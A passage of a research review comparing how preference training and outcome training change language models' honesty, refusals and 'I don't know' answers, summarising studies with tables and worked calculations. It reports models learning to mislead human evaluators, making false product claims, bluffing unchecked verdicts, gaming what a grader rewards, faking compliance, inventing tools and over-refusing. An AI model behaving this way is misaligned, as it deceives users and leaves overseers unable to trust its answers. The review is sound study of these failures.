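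Ren and colleagues compared finished models from different developers, so we can't tell from these rates which training signal produced the lies. The test could be run on a fork, but the lie rate is a percentage of all items, so it can rise even if the model is no more inclined to lie about what it believes. Suppose an SFT checkpoint has a consistent belief on 60% of the items and lies on half of those, a rate of 30%. If further training makes its neutral answers consistent on 90% of the items and it still lies on half of those, the rate rises to 45%. Evading a question instead of lying lowers the rate. In Ren and colleagues' test, no model gave an honest answer on more than 46% of the items, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a consistent belief on at least 27%.

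### One task, two rewards

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the two signals directly. They trained a model once with a reward that imitates limited human judgement and once with a reward based on the correct answer, then had people judge the outputs.

In the reading task, the model gets a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve a problem with 34 tests on average. PPO training started from Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B after SFT on each task.

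For reading, a reward model imitated human judgement. One version was trained on people's verdicts on arguments for this kind of question, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study found that people judged a program by writing about 2.4 simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

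Thirty-five freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering evaluated the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten computing and engineering students evaluated the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written them, and earned more for correct verdicts.

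| Measure | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | −1.8 points | Almost none | Almost none |
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

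The exact change in accuracy for this experiment comes from *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions answered wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. After training, the reading model invented more plausible quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but evaluators more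 easily recognized that it was wrong.

In the other arm, the reading model earned a reward only for the correct choice, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the first arm. On programs, the evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated. But the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The reward scored only the choice, so training did nothing to keep the arguments useful to a reader.

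A small calculation shows why the two rewards should have different effects. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, half of its arguments are convincing whether or not the answer is right, and a judge who can't tell right from wrong gives convincing arguments an extra 0.2 in reward. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum raises the share of convincing arguments from 50% to 88% and leaves accuracy at 50%. If people accept 60% of wrong answers with a convincing argument and 25% of other wrong answers, their false positive rate rises from 43% to 56%. A reward for correct answers would raise accuracy and leave the share of convincing arguments unchanged.

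The experiment tested whether people were misled, and didn't establish whether the model lied. Nobody asked the trained model the same questions neutrally, and a model can argue persuasively for a mistake it would make anyway. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe of internal activations that had separated the good and bad outputs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). On their own programming model, it did little better than chance. This result would fit a model that didn't represent its faulty programs as faulty, but the probe may just have failed to transfer.

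The programming reward also doesn't fit neatly as preference training. A program computed it by running tests, so by the usual definition it is outcome training with a weak checker. The programming comparison is therefore between checking with two tests and checking with all of them, and its result is evidence against careless checking as much as against human approval.

### The missing passages

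The reading experiment had a serious fault. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code and found that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't reward correctness. The model in training received a passage cut to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified the cut version as lacking the information needed for the answer in 86–88% of cases, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the correct answer. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter on about 98% of questions.

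They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, but gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and added reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The text was also missing in the last run, yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have had some effect. But the original fall was only about two points, around the 50% that guessing would give, so whether it appears means little. The 22-point difference from restoring the passages is far more convincing.

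Nobody has yet repeated the human study, so it isn't known whether the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people more than before. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already led to misleading behaviour in products optimized on user feedback. They question how large the effect is when paid annotators supply the judgements. The original study's first author told them that limiting the judges' information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

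The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when the judge has no access to the evidence. This occurs in real preference data, for example when a rater has no time to check a citation, but there's no reason to expect an ordinary preference stage to produce 24-point increases.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Both programming arms probably used the same limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why training on all the tests misled people less. This makes the programming comparison the more reliable of the two, although it has less to do with preferences.

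### Claims that stop following the evidence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure it in models before and after RLHF. In their main test, an assistant in a virtual shop helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G support, but can see only the price. The assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, is told that it doesn't, or isn't told either way. The RLHF had trained the assistant to maximize the customer's immediate satisfaction.

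The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The claims about absent features are close to lies, because the correct information was in the prompt. When the information was missing, the model's confident claims didn't contradict anything it had been given, so they fit Frankfurt's description better.

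Liang and colleagues also condense the behaviour into a Bullshit Index. They estimate the model's belief p from the probability it assigns to the first token of a multiple-choice answer, and set y to 1 if it tells the customer the claim is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. After RLHF it rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

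The table's rows for present and absent features alone would give an index of 0.24 before RLHF and 0.60 after, if the model's beliefs matched its information exactly and we count any claim other than "the product has it" as 0.

A low index doesn't guarantee honesty. A model that always asserted the opposite of its belief would have a correlation of −1 between belief and assertion and an index of 0, the same as a perfectly honest model, so Liang and colleagues also check the sign of the correlation. The index is undefined for a salesman who claims every feature for every product, because a correlation can't be computed when one of the two quantities never varies. The index also correctly treats sincere errors as honest.

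RLHF can change the measurement of belief, which is a harder problem. Preference training often makes token probabilities more extreme, and if it made the multiple-choice readings noisier, the correlation would fall without any change in what the model tells customers. But the main finding doesn't depend on those readings, because the association between the information in the prompt and the model's claims also fell by about half, from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale where 1 is perfect association.

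Outside the shop, the effects were much smaller. A judge model looked for four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. RLHF increased paltering by 57.8% in the shop, but by 7.9% in a broader set of assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions. These counts are less reliable than the claims in the table. Human raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance, though the judge model matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time.

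In the shop experiment, as in the reading experiment, the model was rewarded for satisfying someone who couldn't see the facts, so neither experiment shows that preference training makes models dishonest when the judge can check them. Liang and colleagues also didn't compare their model with an outcome-trained one.

Preference training may have little effect on honesty in released open models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared released SFT and DPO checkpoints from Tülu 3 and MiroThinker, a family built on Qwen3. It measured how often they faked compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that looked dangerous but were deliberately useless. The SFT checkpoints did so slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). With only a few checkpoints of each type, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

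### When a checker pays for a bluff

In outcome training, as in preference training, the judge may be unable to verify an answer. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, a checker can confirm this by running the program. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a bug may show up only on inputs they leave out. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever no test fails, it can be rewarded for calling a buggy program correct every time the tests miss the bug.

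Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out when a model learns to bluff in this way. On a buggy program, let the unchecked verdict "correct" pay b. The verdict "buggy" pays r if the checker accepts the model's counterexample, which happens with probability p. An honest attempt therefore earns pr on average, and it beats the bluff when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

Take p = 0.7 and b = 1, and suppose that four of a model's eight answers to a buggy program are bluffs and four are attempts. If r is also 1, the attempts earn 0.7 on average and the group's mean reward is 0.85. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation then gives each bluff an advantage of +0.15 and the attempts an average of −0.15. The model learns to say "correct", although it can find the bug 70% of the time. If r is 1.5, the attempts earn 1.05 on average, the mean is 1.025, and the attempts have the advantage.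 The break-even value is r = 1/0.7, or about 1.43. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, moves the threshold.)

The experiments used small models and three tasks: finding bugs in Python functions, deciding whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and solving school maths problems on which "I don't know" was the unchecked answer. For the first two, honesty was the share of buggy programs, or of statements that don't follow, that the model identified as such. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run where pr/b, calculated with the success rate before training, was above 1. The results were less simple during training, and in runs just below or far above that threshold.

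**Recovery below the threshold.** The success rate can rise during training because a checker also rewards better counterexamples. With r = 1.35, pr/b starts at 0.945, but it passes 1 if the success rate climbs from 70% to just over 74% before bluffs crowd out the attempts. On the easier version of the logic task, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to 68–85% in all four runs. Honesty collapsed in all four runs of a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. On the harder version, at a ratio of 0.92, none of three runs recovered within 160 steps, though they ended 20–47% honest, compared with almost zero for the control.

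**Early dips above it.** Half of the programs in the training data were correct, and on those "correct" is the right verdict. Each update on them makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs too. The full condition is therefore

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where κ measures the pull from the correct programs and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. In the example with r = 1.5, the left side is about 1.05. If κ starts at 0.3, honesty falls at first, and it begins to rise only after κ has dropped below 0.05. That happens once the model gives a nearly unanimous verdict on the correct programs, which then stop pushing. On code, some runs dipped almost to zero honesty before climbing back. A developer who stopped at the bottom of the dip would draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

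The reward for answering "buggy" is useful only up to a limit, above which the models start calling correct programs buggy too. Measurements before training put this limit at a pr/b of about 2.2 for both code models, which means r = 3.1 in the example. At a ratio of 2, the models recognized correct programs about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, one model recognized only 45% of them and the other 52%.

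These results suggest a training schedule, which Bottman and Oblomkov tried on the harder logic task. They first trained with a generous reward until the success rate had risen, then cut the reward to the level at which fresh runs had failed. Honesty stayed at 67% or above in three runs.

"Honesty" here means giving the right verdict, but a model can also give the wrong one out of ignorance. In one version of the logic task, ignorance doesn't explain the wrong answers, because a linear probe fitted before the reinforcement learning could still read the correct verdict from the model's activations after its answers had collapsed. Wen and colleagues found nothing comparable with the probe in their programming study, but they used a different kind of model and trained the probe on unrelated text.

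The condition concerns rewards that give credit for something without checking it. Outcome training on a maths problem with an answer key gives no such credit, so a bluff has no advantage over an honest attempt. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately built unchecked credit into their rewards, so their results show its effects but not how common it is in practice. Partial credit for a well-formed but wrong answer is one example, and a reward for "I don't know" is another. A human rater also gives unchecked credit when approving a claim they cannot verify, which is roughly what the customers in the virtual shop did.

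### What the model believes the grader wants

In all of these mechanisms, training rewards a habit, which then spreads. A more capable model may instead work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Its honesty would then depend on what it believes about the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit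 promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint sided with the grader over the company's leadership in both directions, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit.

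The clear change during training is in how strongly behaviour follows beliefs about the grader. The first row does not show that dishonesty doubled. Without any documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise well over 40% of the time, and the late checkpoint did so about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, probably because they mention honesty so much.

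In a second experiment, Højmark and colleagues used the same method to teach the checkpoints conflicting preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double or single quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, while the response to documents that set users against developers changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the possibility that the late checkpoint simply absorbed documents on any topic more thoroughly.

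The experiment follows one training run and has no preference-trained counterpart, so it can't show that checkable rewards cause more of this than a reward model would. A model could learn to predict what either kind of grader rewards. The result still complicates any honesty test, including one that compares neutral answers with answers under pressure. A late checkpoint that treats the test as a graded task in which honesty is rewarded could behave during the test like the copy that broke 9% of its promises, and in other work like the copy that broke 87%.

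## How do refusals and “I don't know” answers change?

A model that can't give a truthful or harmless answer can decline to answer. Developers want it to decline some prompts and not others. Training can change how often it declines, for better or worse.

### Three kinds of refusal

A model should refuse to explain how to poison a neighbour because the answer would do harm. Refusing to explain how to kill a process on a computer is a mistake, called over-refusal, because only the wording is alarming. If a teacher asks how many boxes of 12 pencils to buy but doesn't say how many pencils she needs, the model should abstain, for example by asking for the missing number. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly to include "I don't know", an expression of uncertainty, or an answer to only part of the question.

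A single refusal rate mixes these together. Here are invented results for one model before training and after two different kinds of training, with 100 prompts in each row:

| Prompts declined | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Unanswerable questions | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Questions the model could answer | 20 | 5 | 20 |
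| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The overall rate falls by 10 points in both cases, but training A removed only mistaken refusals and training B removed only justified ones.

It can be unclear whether less abstention is an improvement. Tu and colleagues list reduced abstention among the drawbacks of RLVR, but in their table of factual questions they mark fewer unattempted questions as better.

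### Why a correctness reward discourages "I don't know"

Suppose a model gives eight answers to the full pencil question, of which three are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so training makes it rarer. At the exact optimum with β = 0.25, its share falls from 12.5% to 0.6%. This drop does no harm here, because the model now almost always answers the question correctly.

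If the question left out the number of pencils, no answer could earn a reward, so the group would teach the model nothing. A correctness reward therefore doesn't directly teach a model to answer unanswerable questions. But a habit of answering, learned on thousands of answerable problems, may carry over to unanswerable ones. A training set in which every problem has a solution also doesn't train the model to check whether one exists.

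### Refusal rates after outcome training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained two base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using PPO with a correctness reward. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

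They tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions. From UMWP, they used 600 maths word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable. SelfAware has 1,032 factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. SUM has 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague.

After training, nine of the twelve refusal rates (four models on three sets) were 2% or lower. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%. Song and colleagues report that refusal rates could drop by more than 80% in relative terms. Before training, each model's average refusal rate over the three sets was between 0 and 20%, so the average drop can't have been much more than 20 percentage points.

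The starting rates also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 71% of the SelfAware questions in its test format, which is hard to reconcile with an average of at most 20% across three sets that include SelfAware. Song and colleagues used one format before and after training, so the direction of the change they found is convincing, but its size may not be the same with other prompts.

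### Imitation or reward?

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unattempted on a factual quiz that was also given to outcome-trained models. Tu and colleagues present these results from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which pooled the unattempted questions from two factual question sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA. The accuracy and ECE (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) cover only questions that all the models in a family attempted.

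| Model | Unattempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on reasoning traces | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, then outcome training on code | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on reasoning traces | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, then outcome training on maths | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
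| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At 32 billion parameters, the number of unattempted questions fell by 2,429, and imitation training alone accounts for 2,416 of that drop. At 14 billion, the outcome-trained model left one more question unattempted than the imitation-trained model. Imitation therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop, but it left so few questions unattempted that outcome training could not have lowered the number much further.

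The drop is also a difference between models, not a change during one model's training. The SFT models started from the Qwen2.5 base models rather than the Instruct versions, so they never had the post-training in which Qwen2.5-Instruct may have learned to decline. They also imitated traces from DeepSeek-R1, an outcome-trained model, so they may have copied a habit that a reward produced.

The prompt required a "best guess" and a confidence score, so a model that declined to answer broke the instructions, while one that guessed and reported 5% confidence followed them. The 32B imitation model guessed, but with far more confidence than its accuracy justified. Only 3.7% of its answers to the questions that the Instruct model had skipped were right, so it gained about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones. Its ECE on these answers was 0.717, which implies an average stated confidence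 of about 75% if it was overconfident throughout.

Of DeepSeek-R1's answers to the questions that V3 had skipped, 11.4% were right, or about one for every eight wrong answers, compared with one for every 26 from the 32B imitation model. By the same calculation, R1's average confidence in these answers was about 49%. R1 was also more accurate and better calibrated than V3 on the questions that both attempted. But Zeng and colleagues note that R1 isn't a direct continuation of V3, so the comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the improvement or the extra guesses.

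Zhai and colleagues tested the same two DeepSeek models on answerable and unanswerable questions. R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions than the other model on all three test sets. The largest difference was on multiple-choice questions, where R1 declined 9.1% and the other model declined 31.2%. R1 also wrongly declined fewer answerable questions on the two sets that included them.

Reasoning models don't always abstain less, though. Zeng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wei and colleagues in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 left more factual questions unattempted than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

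### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others are subjective, out of date, or missing information. For several maths and science sets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, which removed information needed to answer it. A small judge model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

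Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than their ordinary counterparts. Both learned to reason through SFT on another model's traces, so this is not a finding about reinforcement learning, although many readers take it as one. The benchmark's evidence on outcome training comes from Tülu 3, where abstention fell during the RLVR stage. Post-training as a whole still raised abstention above the base model's level, except on questions with missing context.

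The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't openly abstain when it isn't. If so, these models may lack only the habit of declining, which training can supply.

### Adding a reward for declining

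Song and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unsolvable versions. The model received a reward of 1 for answering a solvable problem correctly or answering "I don't know" to an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else. The table shows refusal rates after training with and without these unsolvable problems.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
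| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Average accuracy on five sets of answerable maths problems fell by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems were unsolvable, and at 50% most of the models lost more accuracy. Checks showed that about 13% of the problems o3-mini rewrote were faulty, so a better dataset might reduce accuracy less.

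All the answerable test questions in Song and colleagues' study were mathematical, so the model trained only on maths could have reached its 99% on SelfAware by declining factual questions in general. The score therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing answerable questions from the same sources as the unanswerable ones. They also wanted the model to identify what was missing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT on 4,600 worked examples, then with GRPO on a mix with about 30% unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" received a reward of 0.3, or 1 if a verifier model judged that the answer also correctly identified what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer got 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1.

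| Model | Right, answerable | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Also identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 (the full method) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for needless "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

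Zhai and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the starting model. The version trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher on the answerable ones, but it almost never declined to answer, as expected with a reward for correctness alone.

Suppose the model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable, and would answer correctly half the time if it is answerable. If the model can always identify the gap, the expected reward for declining is u without the penalty and u − (1 − u) with it, while the expected reward for answering is 0.5(1 − u). Declining is then the better choice when u is above 33% without the penalty and above 60% with it. With the penalty, the model therefore needs stronger evidence that a question has no answer before it declines.

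Prompting alone can also make a model decline unanswerable questions much more often. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained 3B model's rate of declining such questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. The same method hardly changed the 7B model's rate (47.2% to 45.9%), so prompting isn't a dependable substitute for training.

### How large should the reward be?

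A question can have an answer that the model doesn't know, and then a checker can't tell whether "I don't know" is sincere. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a fixed reward r for it, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so declining pays when

$$p < \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

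Two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, were trained on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The break-even column shows the result of applying the formula to the rewards used in training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance of being right | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
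| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The results fit the formula well. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 declining never scores better on average than guessing, and neither model declined. Granite's accuracy was 47% when it had to answer everything, and it switched from answering to declining as the break-even point rose past that level. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

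At r = 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%, so it would probably have correctly answered nearly half of the questions it declined. As with the bluffing threshold, a reward for an unchecked answer works only within a certain range, which depends on the model.

The method failed on open-ended maths because Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers, which gave training too few such answers to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then used SFT before outcome training to teach it to decline 30% of the problems, chosen at random. The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. They point out that this halves the starting model's errors, but outcome training alone, with a different value of r, had reached 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, the one given SFT first had 31 percentage points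 fewer right answers and 8 points fewer wrong ones.

### Inventing a missing tool

Models that act as agents call tools, which are programs for tasks such as looking up the time or the weather. If the right tool isn't available, the model should say so. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reasoning Trap* with requests for 296 tools. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other. They counted how often it invented a tool or, in the second test, misused the irrelevant one.

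Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, using the same data and reward. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
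| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step contributes more to the increase than reinforcement learning does. The comparison is well controlled, but the version with reasoning also learned far more from the reward (its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version without reasoning). Comparing checkpoints with equal scores would show whether reasoning has an effect beyond this difference in learning.

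Failures also rose when the model was trained only on grade-school maths, which involves no tools, so the problem can carry over from unrelated tasks. Training by imitation had a similar effect. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers invented tools 74.3% of the time when it had none.

Results from later models suggest that reasoning doesn't have to cause this. Qwen3-8B can reason or answer directly. When no tool was available, it invented one 5.4% of the time with reasoning and 4.1% without, a difference of about four requests. When it had an irrelevant tool, the difference was much larger, with rates of 56.8% with reasoning and 36.2% without.

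### Harmful requests after outcome training

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues argue that RLVR leaves safety intact. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training on maths or code. The average rate of harmful answers across the models fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT on reasoning traces.

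The averages hide large differences between models. These are the rates of harmful answers on BeaverTails, the largest set, with 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
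| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large improvements are in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before RLVR. The Instruct models are a better test of whether refusals survive, because only they had already had the kind of post-training that teaches refusals. On BeaverTails, all three Instruct models gave harmful answers more often after RLVR, and the 32B model's increase of almost 6 points is well beyond sampling error. On the four smaller sets, the Instruct models' rates rose in some cases and fell in others.

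SFT still did much more damage than RLVR, but it also changed the model much more. On the 2024 AIME, the two SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%, up from 13.3%. The RLVR model reached 16.7%, a gain of one problem out of 30.

Cho and colleagues also prove that, at the exact optimum, a model's safety doesn't change if safety is statistically independent of success on the task. This is the amplification result for agreement applied to safety, so it too leaves out any change that carries over from maths prompts to harmful requests. They derive a worst-case limit on the change, but it is often too loose to help. If training raised accuracy on the pencil question from 37.5% to 100%, the limit would be 1.29, although safety can't change by more than 1. The KL penalties in their runs were very weak (β of 0.0001 and 0.001), so the theory gives little assurance about these models.

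Tu and colleagues cite less reassuring studies, in which automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) almost always succeeded against leading reasoning models. Success rates rose with more attempts and longer contexts. These studies tested finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of long reasoning traces or missing safety training.

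Cho and colleagues measured harmful content rather than refusals. Their classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model that tries to comply but answers poorly can look safe. Because every prompt was harmful, their results can't show whether refusals of harmless requests changed.

### Preference training can move refusals either way

A judge can prefer a refusal, but a correctness checker normally can't. Preference training can therefore teach all three kinds of declining, including the mistaken kind. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests that sound alarming, and raters prefer the refusal 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 45% of these requests. If raters instead prefer the helpful answer 55% of the time, refusals fall to 1.5%. A small change in the instructions to raters could therefore greatly change how often the model refuses.

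XSTest and OR-Bench are two public tests built to detect this. Both include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, alongside requests that are harmful. Both kinds are needed because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful requests. Running the two tests on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model would show whether the preference stage taught it to tell the requests apart or only changed how readily it refuses.

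Yin and colleagues tried to stop their model from inventing tools without making it refuse tasks it could do. They built preference pairs for both problems. When the right tool was missing, they chose an answer acknowledging this and rejected one with a made-up tool. They also included cases where the tool was available, preferring an answer that used it over a refusal. DPO on these pairs lowered the invention rate from 90.2% to 55.8%, while a plain instruction not to use unlisted tools lowered it only to 87.5%.

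The score on tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. DPO reversed about 60% of the increase in invented tools, but also lost about half of the model's gain in tool use. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but one DPO run is limited evidence for that. Covering requests with missing tools in the original training reward, as Song and colleagues did with unsolvable maths problems, might avoid some of the loss.

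## Do models follow instructions less well after either kind of training?

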